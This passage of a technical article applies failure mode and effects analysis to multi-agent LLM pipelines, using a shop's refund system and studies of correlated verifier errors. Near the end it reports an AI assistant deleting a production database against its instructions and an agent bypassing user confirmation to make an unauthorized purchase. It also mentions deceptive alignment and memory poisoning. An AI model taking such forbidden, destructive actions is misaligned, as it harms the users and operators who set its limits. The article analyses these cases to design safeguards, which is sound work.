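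| 5 | Planning agent to checking agent | Missing: the handoff omits an earlier refund of $20 | The checking agent sees no earlier refund | The checking agent approves the full price | The shop refunds $65.50 on a $45.50 kettle |
| 6 | Checking agent to planning agent | Missing: the rejection gives no reason | The planning agent lacks the information to correct its proposal | The agent submits the same proposal again | The customer waits until a person steps in |
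| 7 | Checking agent to human approver | Same words, different meaning: "checked" covers the amount but not the policy | The approver assumes the policy check is done | The approver accepts a wrong proposal | The shop pays a large refund it does not owe |
| 8 | Refund tool to planning agent | Late: the refund goes through, but the confirmation misses the time limit | The context reports a timeout | The agent requests the refund again | The shop pays $91 |

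Row 8 shows why it helps to trace the effects one level at a time. An analyst who stopped at the local effect would record only a slow reply. The refund tool instructs the bank to pay, and the bank pays. The confirmation takes 40 seconds, but the orchestrator stops waiting after 30 and reports a timeout. The planning agent's context would look the same if the bank had never received the instruction, in which case a second request would be correct. The checking agent compares $45.50 with the price of the kettle and approves the second request.

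The last column assumes that no safeguard intervenes, since under the ECSS standard analysts rate severity by the worst potential consequence and ignore existing safeguards. Without this rule, the analyst might record the end effect in row 4 as a short delay, because the $4,550 refund goes to a human approver who would probably reject it. The worksheet would then no longer show how much depends on the approver.

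The failure in row 7 does harm only if the proposal is already wrong. The approver is a safety item, so the analyst assumes that a wrong proposal has arrived, as the 1980 military standard requires for such items. In the other rows, the analyst assumes that only the listed failure has occurred.

### Rating the failures and choosing actions

The second half of the worksheet gives the current means of detection, the ratings and the planned action. The ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) are illustrative and run from 1 to 10 here. A high D means the failure is unlikely to be caught before the money is transferred, and later detection doesn't count.

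| Row | Detection today | S | O | D | Risk priority number | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checking agent, which sees the same old clause | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 | Remove expired policies from the search index |
| 2 | The checking agent may notice that the proposal cites no clause | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 | Return a "nothing found" status that sends the case to a person |
| 3 | The checking agent may notice that the products differ | 7 | 2 | 7 | 98 | Compare the order's account with the customer's in code |
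| 4 | The human approver, because the amount is above $100 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 | State the unit in the record and cap refunds in code |
| 5 | None, unless the customer mentions the earlier refund | 5 | 5 | 9 | 225 | Give the checking agent the payment history directly |
| 6 | A limit on repeated proposals | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 | Require a reason with every rejection |
| 7 | The approver may open the policy anyway | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 | List each completed check and its evidence |
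| 8 | A nightly comparison with the bank's records | 5 | 4 | 10 | 200 | Give each refund an identifier and pay it only once |

The severity ratings depend partly on whether the shop can get its money back, and published schemes differ on this. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, gives financial transfers as an example of an irreversible outcome. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) places managing financial accounts in a tier of "significant but recoverable" harm. Both can be right about the shop, which could ask a customer to return $45.50 but would have trouble recovering it from a stranger.

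The severity of an exchange depends on the most harmful action it can lead to, which may be several steps away. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a tool's output can influence all of the model's later reasoning. Row 4, the most severe in the worksheet, begins with a correct record from the order tool. Rating tools only by what they can do can therefore understate severity. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for example, gives read-only access to internal data a weight of 0.5 and irreversible actions such as wire transfers a weight of 5, so the order tool would count a tenth as much as the refund tool.

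Row 8 gets the worst detection rating because the nightly comparison would almost certainly find the duplicate payment, but only after the money has gone. ECSS requires analysts to flag any failure whose detection and recovery take longer than the time until irreversible harm, and to recommend a correction. More frequent comparisons with the bank would still leave a delay before detection, whereas the identifier prevents the second payment. The identifier has to stay the same when the planning agent tries again, so the orchestrator should create it once for each complaint.

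One control can prevent the failures in several rows. If the refund tool's code refuses any payment that would bring total refunds above what the customer paid, it blocks the $4,550 refund in row 4, the $65.50 total in row 5 and the second $45.50 in row 8. The identifier is still needed, because the tool could pay a partial refund of $20 twice without reaching the cap. The cap also doesn't prevent the failures in rows 1 and 2, where the amount is right but the shop owes no refund.

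Adding the cap creates a new exchange, because the refund tool now must read the payment history. If that history is an hour out of date, the cap can let a duplicate through. Duphily asks analysts to consider whether a check has failure modes of its own, and to repeat the affected part of the analysis after every design change.

A cheaper option would be to tell the planning agent to verify its work before it finishes. An experiment on command-line tasks suggests that such general advice does little. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, who work at the company Failproof AI, wrote rules that watch for situations that had preceded earlier failures. When one arises, the rule gives the agent a specific instruction or blocks a command. For example, if an agent starts a server and tries to finish before checking that it will keep running, a rule tells it to restart the server separately and test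 it. They ran a mid-tier GPT-5.6 model twice on each of the 14 tasks to which the rules applied:

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Specific rules | 17 |
| No intervention | 11 |
| General review text at the same moments | 10 |
| Instruction to verify on every task | 11 |
| Instruction to reconsider on every task | 12 |

The specific rules beat the general review text by 25 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error (95% interval 7 to 46 points, p = 0.061). The agent took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts under the specific rules and in 11 to 14 of 24 under the other conditions. Agarwal and Jain had derived the rules from failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller. For the shop, the result suggests that a rule such as "add up all refunds on this order before approving" would work better than "check carefully".

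### How many runs does an occurrence rating need?

Engineers can look up a failure rate for a valve, but not for a planning agent whose output varies from run to run. Agarwal and Jain also ran three GPT-5.6 models twice on 87 tasks without any rules. For each model, 16 to 19 tasks, or about one in five, succeeded in only one of the two attempts, so a single run would have been misleading for those tasks.

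Even a long series of successes supports only a weak claim. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with *n* clean runs at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the shop handles 2,000 complaints a week, that would be about 20 failures a week.

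Defining the ratings numerically shows how little the 300 clean runs narrow the occurrence rating. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%. Suppose the shop uses those end points for ratings 1 and 10 and spaces the others by equal ratios, so that each step slightly more than doubles the rate. The 300 clean runs are then compatible with every rating from 1 to 7. Supporting the occurrence rating of 2 in row 4 would require nearly 14,000 clean runs, and supporting a rating of 1 would require about 30,000. A few observed failures do not narrow the range much either. Three failures in 300 runs give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, which covers ratings 5 to 9.

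Running the same complaint 300 times measures the failure rate for only that complaint. For this reason, Agarwal and Jain treat each task, rather than each attempt, as the unit of analysis. The shop needs to run many different complaints, some of them more than once.

Choosing the test cases well can reduce the number of runs. The failure in row 5 can occur only if the customer has already had a partial refund. If 2% of complaints meet this condition, 300 randomly chosen complaints will include about six that do. The shop could instead test 300 different complaints that all involve an earlier partial refund. If the handoff mentions the refund every time, the failure rate is at most about 1% in those cases and 0.02% (1% of 2%) across all complaints. A random sample would need about 15,000 runs without a failure to support the same figure. Reliability engineers call this concentration on difficult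 conditions accelerated testing, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends it for agents. It works only if the shop knows how common the condition is and the test cases resemble real ones.

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a change to the model, the prompt, the documents or the tools may also invalidate evidence from the earlier configuration, and the developers then have to retest the affected parts. A new model might mention earlier refunds more reliably but misread cents more often, so a better average score would not justify keeping the old ratings. The worksheet should record the versions and the number of runs behind each occurrence rating, and label any rating without runs as a judgment. ECSS requires engineering judgment when specific failure rates are unavailable, so a guess is legitimate if readers can tell that it is a guess.

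Detection ratings need the same treatment, because a language model that checks another model also varies from run to run. The shop can test both its checking agent and its human approver by inserting known errors into proposals and counting how many each approves. On the medical scale, a detection rating of 1 means that less than one failure in 10,000 escapes notice, and a rating of 10 means that more than one in five does. If the ratings in between are spaced by equal ratios, the 4 in row 4 corresponds to an approver who misses only about one unit error in 1,000. A person who approves dozens of refunds a day may do much worse. If the approver misses one in four, the detection rating rises to 10 and the risk priority number rises from 72 to 180.

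### What the risk priority number hides

Rows 4 and 6 both score 72, one as 9 × 2 × 4 and the other as 3 × 6 × 4, so a $4,550 payment and a delayed reply would get the same repair priority. In total, 24 combinations of ratings give 72.

The ratings only rank failures, but multiplying them treats them as measured quantities. On the occurrence scale above, a rating of 6 means a rate about 22 times that of a rating of 2, but it only triples the risk priority number. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), an analysis of radiotherapy checks, describes its framework as only semi-quantitative because its scores are ordinal values that experts assigned.

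Converting the two rows to money shows which failure is worse. The unit error costs the shop $4,504.50 each time it gets through. If a delayed reply costs $5 in staff time, the unit error is about 900 times as expensive. The delayed reply is 22 times as common, so if both are equally likely to be detected, the unit error costs about 40 times as much per complaint. This calculation also depends on guesses, but the shop can check each of them against its records, whereas nobody can check whether a severity of 9 is three times a severity of 3.

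A simple safeguard is to consider severity before the risk priority number. ECSS treats any failure with catastrophic consequences as critical, however unlikely it is. The shop could likewise require an action for every row with a severity of 8 or more, which would move row 4 from joint last to first. It can then use the risk priority number to help sort the remaining rows, as long as it gives little weight to differences as small as that between 90 and 98.

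### Published FMEAs of AI agents

Few publications apply FMEA to AI agents, and they differ in what each row describes. The AI-FMEA table in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* has 12 rows. Some describe a component, such as a model that produces unsupported text, while others describe an exchange, such as the loss of information when agents summarize for one another, or the behavior of a whole group. The table has no severity, occurrence or detection ratings, so it works as a checklist for the early steps but does not rank the failures. The same paper describes a case similar to the shop's expired policy, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

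*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* reports 220 runs of an early-stage agent system on an artificial auditing task, built from 120 bundles of documents, some with planted errors. Monitors flagged problems within single runs, across runs and in the structure of the system. Fixed rules then assigned each finding a severity and sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. The researchers wrote these rules, so the severities, unlike the counts, are not measurements.

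One monitor found the same gap in the system's integration in every run. The planted errors made no detectable difference to the results, because the structural defects masked them. The researchers conclude that developers should repair such defects before measuring errors on individual tasks. They chose a system with known integration defects, so the study does not show how common these are elsewhere. For the shop, it suggests that if every order record lacks a unit, developers should fix that before measuring how often the agent misapplies the refund policy.

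Work on the risks of advanced AI tends to use the component as the unit of analysis. In a sample entry from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the component is the mechanism that aligns an AI system with its developers' aims. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, and the cause is training that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers. The entry rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero", and the resulting criticality as extreme. The criticality rating depends almost entirely on the severity, because the occurrence rating is so vague.

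Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announces a list that pairs failure modes with their effects and controls, three of the main columns of an FMEA. It singles out memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful content in an agent's stored memory, as particularly insidious. Syed and colleagues rate the severity of 12 types of agent failure, such as unsafe tool use and data leakage, and say the ratings are their own illustrative judgments.

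A related method makes each row a path through several parts of the system. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, divide a system into seven layers, including data, computation, action and time. At each layer a path can involve corruption, delay, omission, replay or "coupling abuse". In these terms, row 8 would be a delay in the payment result followed by a replay of the refund. They assume that an attacker causes the failure, but the same path can arise by accident. Each path gets a risk score:

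$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F \cdot R_i \cdot E \cdot S \cdot A}{K}$$

The numerator is the product of the threat's frequency (F), how reachable the path is (Rᵢ), how easy it is to exploit (E), the severity of the final consequence (S) and how far the damage spreads (A). K measures the effect of the controls as the simulated probability of a catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them, so a K of 2 means the controls halve that probability. Only controls on the path affect K. The shop's approval threshold, for instance, would not change K for a duplicate refund of $45.50, because neither payment reaches the approver.

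Karim and colleagues applied the method to a warehouse robot and a banking agent. The robot's score was 2,563,283, but this precision is misleading because the inputs were default values. The researchers explain that the scores are suitable only for comparisons and do not correspond to money or physical damage.

| Work | What it analyzes | What one row represents | Basis of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
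| *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* | AI systems in general, including agents | A component, an exchange or a group behavior | No ratings |
| *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* | An artificial auditing task | A monitor's finding | Findings from 220 runs, with severities from fixed rules |
| *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* | Advanced AI | A component | Judgment |
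| Karim and colleagues | A warehouse robot and a banking agent | A path through several layers | Default values and simulation |

None of these four works both gives individual exchanges their own rows and reports a measured failure rate for each row. They show that engineers can adapt the FMEA format to agents, but they provide no evidence on whether an interface worksheet finds more failures than a component worksheet. A team could test this by having separate groups analyze the same pipeline, each using one kind of worksheet, and comparing their lists with the failures that occur in use.

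## What changes when two or more things fail together?

A wrong order number does little harm if a later check catches it, and a broken check does no harm as long as every order number is right. An analyst who considers one failure at a time can therefore rate both as minor, although together they send a stranger the customer's money. In the shop's refund pipeline, the two failures can combine in four ways:

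| | The checking agent works | The checking agent approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| The order number is right | The customer gets the refund | The customer gets the refund |
| The order number is wrong | The agent rejects the refund, and the customer waits a little longer | A stranger gets the money |

Analyzing one failure at a time covers every cell except the last, in which the error and the broken check occur together. Rating severity as if there were no safeguards, as in the shop's worksheet, accounts for the stranger's refund but doesn't show how often the two failures coincide.

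### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The share of orders that go wrong is the probability of the error times the probability that the verifier misses it when it occurs:

$$\Pr(\text{error gets through}) = \Pr(\text{error}) \times \Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{error})$$

Suppose 5% of refund orders carry a wrong identifier and an independent verifier misses 10% of them. (All figures for the shop are illustrative.) Then 5% × 10% = 0.5% of orders get through with the wrong identifier. Now suppose the planning agent tends to confuse customers who share a surname, and the verifier runs on the same model and confuses them too. If it misses 60% of the wrong identifiers, 3% of orders get through with the wrong identifier. With 2,000 refund orders a week, the shop makes 60 wrong payments instead of 10.

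The miss rate depends on the kind of errors as well as on the verifier. If the shop tests the verifier by changing digits at random, it might correctly measure a miss rate of 10%, while the verifier misses 60% of the errors that the planning agent makes. Han (2026) therefore argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that developers have to measure a verifier on the generator's own errors. Inserting known errors into proposals is an easy way to find out whether a checking agent works at all, but it can make the agent look much better than it is.

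A common cause is a condition that makes several parts fail together, such as a shared model or an outdated document that two agents both read.

Common causes also limit what a second verifier can add. Suppose this model always misses half of the wrong identifiers and misses the other half 20% of the time, which gives the same overall miss rate of 60%. Two such verifiers both miss 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 52% of the errors, so 2.6% of orders still go wrong. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 1.8% (5% × 60% × 60%). Even with 100 of these verifiers, 2.5% of orders would go wrong. A few lines of code that compare the account numbers would help much more, because similar surnames do not affect the comparison. If this code is the second check and misses 1% of the errors for unrelated reasons, only 0.03% of orders go wrong (5% × 60% × 1%).

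### How often do language models share mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. In a second set, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

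A verifier bought from another company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, so they do not directly give the probability that a verifier misses an error. They are most relevant when the verifier works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

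*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models with verifiers from their own and other model families. The verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves, from their own family, and from other models whose output resembled their own.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) used questions about medical images to separate a verifier's tendency to accept its own wrong answers from general leniency. Each verifier judged wrong answers from six models in a fresh context, with no sign of which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were higher when the verifier had produced the answer itself, even after adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that are easy for any verifier to accept.

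A fresh context may still solve part of the problem. Han cites a study of 14 open models that missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors in a self-check but caught the same errors when the text came from outside. The effect in *Verification Mirage* remains even when the verifier can't see the original conversation.

It is less clear how much a review by a different model helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside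 model, did no better than same-model review. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews, so those results are less certain.

The mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, which matters to the shop at least as much as the difference between the pairs. The errors were also planted, so the test provides little evidence about errors that the writing model tends both to make and to overlook.

Voting is also less reliable when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but including weaker models can also lower a majority vote's score below that of the best model, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

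At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. It is therefore doubtful that the 98.4% reflects knowledge that voting fails to recover, as the paper interprets it.

### What each extra check adds

Checks can be correlated even if they exchange no messages, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Han uses α for the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. It might be close to 0 for an obvious error and close to 1 for one that exploits a blind spot. The probability that two checks both accept a wrong answer is the average of α², which exceeds the square of the average by the variance of α:

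$$E[\alpha^2] = \bar{\alpha}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\alpha)$$

Multiplying the average miss rates of several checks underestimates how often an error gets past all of them, unless every error is equally hard to spot, in which case the variance is zero and the product is correct. The underestimate grows with each added check. Errors that survive the first check are disproportionately the ones this kind of check tends to miss, so the second check has a harder set to catch than the first.

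In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong at the start. Each check accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
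| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first check reduces failures as much as expected. With five checks, a developer who assumes independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20, and with ten, by a factor of about 3,000. Han chose these parameters and tested the theory on synthetic data, so the table shows how large the error can get, not its size in a typical pipeline.

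Extra checks can also do harm if they sometimes reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check helps. But some wrong answers pass nearly every time, and few right ones do. Repeated checks therefore eventually eliminate right answers faster than wrong ones, which makes the accepted answers less reliable.

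### Testing a promise of 3.4 errors per million

Some developers promise very high reliability through redundancy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that splits a task into small steps and uses at least five model runs for each. It groups similar answers, chooses one from the largest group, and can increase the number of runs to 13 if the vote is close. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million.

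If an odd number *n* of voters are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the probability that a majority of at least *m* voters is wrong is:

$$P = \sum_{j=m}^{n} \frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\,p^{j}\,(1-p)^{n-j}, \qquad m = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

With an individual error rate of 5%, the formula gives five voters a combined error rate of 0.116%. For the full system, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million across three business uses. They present this as the result of an evaluation, but their appendix derives it from the formula, and they do not state how many steps they tested. Demonstrating such a rate by testing would take nearly 900,000 error-free steps. The formula also gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 voters, not 3.4, so the reported result is the target rate.

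The larger problem is independence. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors of different model families at about 0.08 and give a formula for correlated voters. It assumes that a fraction ρ of the time, all voters are right or wrong together:

$$P_{\text{corr}} = (1-\rho)\,P + \rho\,p$$

With ρ = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the target.

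All-or-nothing agreement is a pessimistic way to model correlation. Under one of Han's models, in which some steps are harder than others for every voter, the same correlation gives roughly 1,900 errors per million. Voting loses the promised reliability under either model, but cutting the error rate from one voter's 5% to 0.4% or 0.2% would still be a large improvement.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This does not follow from their formula, which gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005 when set equal to the target with 13 voters. No pair of language models in the studies above is close to that independent, and voters that can see one another's answers may also conform to them.

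Assuming that errors are independent can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. Patel and colleagues calculate that a model with 99% accuracy per step completes only 36.6% of 100-step tasks without an error. If the same errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more tasks finish without one. Correlation can therefore make a long chain of steps more reliable, even though it makes redundant checks less valuable.

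### Estimates for a whole failure path

The same assumption of independence affects risk scores for failures that pass through several parts. Karim and colleagues multiply factors such as frequency and severity, then divide by the effectiveness of the controls. They acknowledge that they treat the multiplied factors as independent, and they warn that overlapping controls can bias the result.

Suppose the shop has two controls on large refunds, a checking agent and a human approver, and each alone halves the probability of a wrong payment. If they fail independently, together they divide it by four. But both may rely on the price that the planning agent quotes. A misread price then gets past both of them, so dividing by four overstates the protection.

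Karim and colleagues allow analysts to multiply the effects of controls only if those effects are approximately separate, and require a joint model otherwise. To get the number it needs for a joint model, the shop can collect wrong proposals that the checking agent has approved and measure what share the human approver also misses. The approver's miss rate on all wrong proposals would probably be lower, so using it would make the result too optimistic.

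### Faults planted in agent teams

Researchers can also plant faults and measure how far they spread. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in six multi-agent systems. In one method, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that the agent would make subtle errors. In the other, the researchers intercepted the agent's messages and by default replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on code, math, translation and text evaluation.

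| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges agents that also talk to one another | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk back and forth | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of planting faults. The size of the hierarchical drop is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods instead of 5.5%.

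Hierarchy itself may not explain the resilience. The study tested only two systems of each structure, and one linear and one flat system worked only on code, the task where performance fell most. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the higher-level agent seeing several answers to the same subtask, which let it choose a healthy agent's answer over the faulty one. If they are right, a linear pipeline with a second source for each critical answer might do nearly as well.

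Adding checks repaired most of the damage in one linear system. A faulty coder cut the system's score on code from 76.2 to 43.3. Instructing the agents to challenge one another's work and adding an inspector to correct their messages raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This is close to a best case for checking, because the inspector was never faulty and the errors were introduced deliberately rather than arising from the inspector's own blind spots.

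Two examples from the same study show why analysts cannot simply add up the effects of separate failures. In the first, the agents found a bug in a program but accepted the same bug when a false comment beside it marked it as corrected. That comment would have done no harm beside working code. In the second, a planted error drew the agents' attention to a section of code that already contained another error, and they fixed both. Planted errors sometimes raised a system's score, in one case by 12.1%.

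A more recent study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared team structures on ordinary tasks without planting faults. It ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each structure the same tools and a matched computing budget. It found that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

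This amplification factor does not count wrong results. It estimates, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The published success rates allow a direct comparison of how often each structure failed:

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
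| Decentralized (agents debate) | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid (coordinator and debate) | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized (coordinator) | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while the other structures failed at almost the same rate as a single agent. After Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, amplification had no significant relation to performance (p = 0.658). The poor result for independent agents also reflects how the researchers built those teams, because the final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

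A central agent can spread errors as well as contain them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors like an infection. If β is the rate at which agents pass an error on and δ the rate at which they drop it, an early error grows when

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who communicates with whom, a measure of how strongly the structure itself amplifies spread. In the experiments, errors rapidly saturated teams that communicated through a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralized ones.

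This result is compatible with the benefit of hierarchy if the central agent's behavior matters more than its position. A coordinator can stop an error by comparing answers, but if it only forwards messages, it passes the error to every agent. The coordinator is also a common cause of failure, since a mistake in its own work reaches every agent it directs.

Visible faults seem to be easier to handle than silent ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and injected tool faults, such as timeouts and malformed responses, with a probability of 20%. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy. In the customer-service benchmark, however, the most common violation for every model was wrong charges and refunds, which produce no error message. Two silent failures together are therefore more worrying than two visible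 ones.

### A deleted production database

Rabanser and colleagues also cite a 2025 incident at Replit, a company whose AI assistant writes and runs software for its users. The assistant deleted a production database, the live copy that an application depends on, despite instructions that forbade it. For this to happen, four conditions had to hold together:

- The assistant issued a command that deleted the data.
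- The prohibition in its instructions did not stop it.
- Its access rights covered the live database and allowed deletion.
- No program or person blocked the command before it took effect.

An analyst who treated these as four independent failures would multiply four small probabilities and conclude that the incident was almost impossible. But the first two conditions have a common cause. The model that chose the command was also the part of the system that had to apply the prohibition, so whatever led it to delete the data probably defeated the instruction as well. If the assistant issues a destructive command in 1% of sessions and ignores instructions in 1% of sessions, the two could coincide in nearly 1% of sessions rather than in one in 10,000. (These rates are illustrative too.)

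The other two conditions, broad access rights and the lack of a block, were part of how the system was set up rather than things that went wrong that day. Neither does harm while the assistant issues only safe commands, so each could pass as a minor weakness in a worksheet that considers failures one at a time. With both in place, a single bad command was enough to delete the database.

This analysis holds whatever led the assistant to issue the command. If the assistant had worked on a separate copy of the database, or if its account had lacked permission to delete, the same command would have left the live data intact. Unlike a more strongly worded instruction, neither safeguard would have depended on the model that issued the command.

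The same test applies to requests for human approval. In another case from Rabanser et al., OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorized purchase. If a model decides when to ask for confirmation, the approval step can fail with the model. The shop's refund tool should therefore enforce the $100 approval limit in its own code.

### Choosing which pairs to examine

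The eight rows of the shop's worksheet form 28 pairs, which a team could discuss in an afternoon. The 99 questions behind the worksheet form 4,851 pairs, and most of them are not worth discussing. A late policy search and a missing reason for a rejection, for example, have little to do with each other. An analyst can find most of the important pairs by looking for a shared model, shared data, or a hidden failure behind a check:

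| What to look for | Pair in the refund pipeline | How to test or break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | The planning agent misreads an exception in the policy, and the checking agent misreads it the same way | Give the checking agent real errors from the planning agent, and write the clearest rules in code |
| Shared data | The planning agent quotes a wrong price, and the checking agent compares the refund with that quote | Let the checking agent read the order record itself |
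| Hidden failure behind a check | The planning agent picks the wrong order, and the code that compares accounts has stopped running | Send a known wrong order through the check at regular intervals |

Two agents can still share a source after a repair. If both read the order record directly, they no longer depend on the same quote, but an error in the record still affects both. The analyst should trace each piece of evidence to where it enters the pipeline and ask whether the check has any other source. For the price, another source could be the bank's record of what the customer paid.

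The risk from a hidden failure depends on how long the check stays broken before anyone notices. Suppose the account comparison silently stops working once every 300 days on average. If the shop tests it every 30 days, each failure lasts about 15 days on average, so the check is broken about 5% of the time. If 5% of orders have wrong identifiers, the broken check would miss wrong identifiers on about 0.25% of all orders. Testing daily would cut that to about 0.008%, even if the check broke just as often.

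That calculation assumes that the check keeps working when errors become more common, but a software update can both increase errors and break the check. If the shop changes the format of its order numbers, the planning agent may start to confuse them while the comparison code fails to read them. The shop should therefore run the test after every update as well as every day, using an order number in the new format.

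## What do labelled traces show about where multi-agent systems fail?

A worksheet lists the failures a team could think of, and its ratings are often guesses. To find out which failures actually happen, several research groups have collected traces of agent systems at work and labelled what went wrong. The best-known result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). About 12% of the failure labels in the MAST data describe a clear breakdown in communication between agents. On a looser reading, about 40% could be interface failures, and the labels are not detailed enough to show which reading is right.

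### Building the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues had annotators read 150 traces without a preset list of categories. The annotators described each problem they saw and merged similar descriptions until further traces showed no new kinds of problem. This approach, which social scientists call grounded theory, can pick up failures nobody expected, as long as a reader can see them in the trace.

An early workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 failure modes in four categories, and the final version lists 14 in three. The researchers also renamed one category from "specification issues" to "system design issues" without changing its five modes. The old name misleadingly suggested that developers had written poor instructions, when one of the most common modes in the category is an agent disobeying the instructions for its task.

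To check that the definitions were clear, three annotators labelled the same traces independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each marks a failure mode as present in 15% of traces. If they chose those traces at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time (0.15² + 0.85²), so an actual agreement of 94% gives a kappa of only about 0.76.

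The human annotators' agreement of 0.88 is high, but the published data cover only 19 traces. Those traces were spread over four rounds, during which the list of failure modes shrank from 18 to 14, so few of them can have tested the final list.

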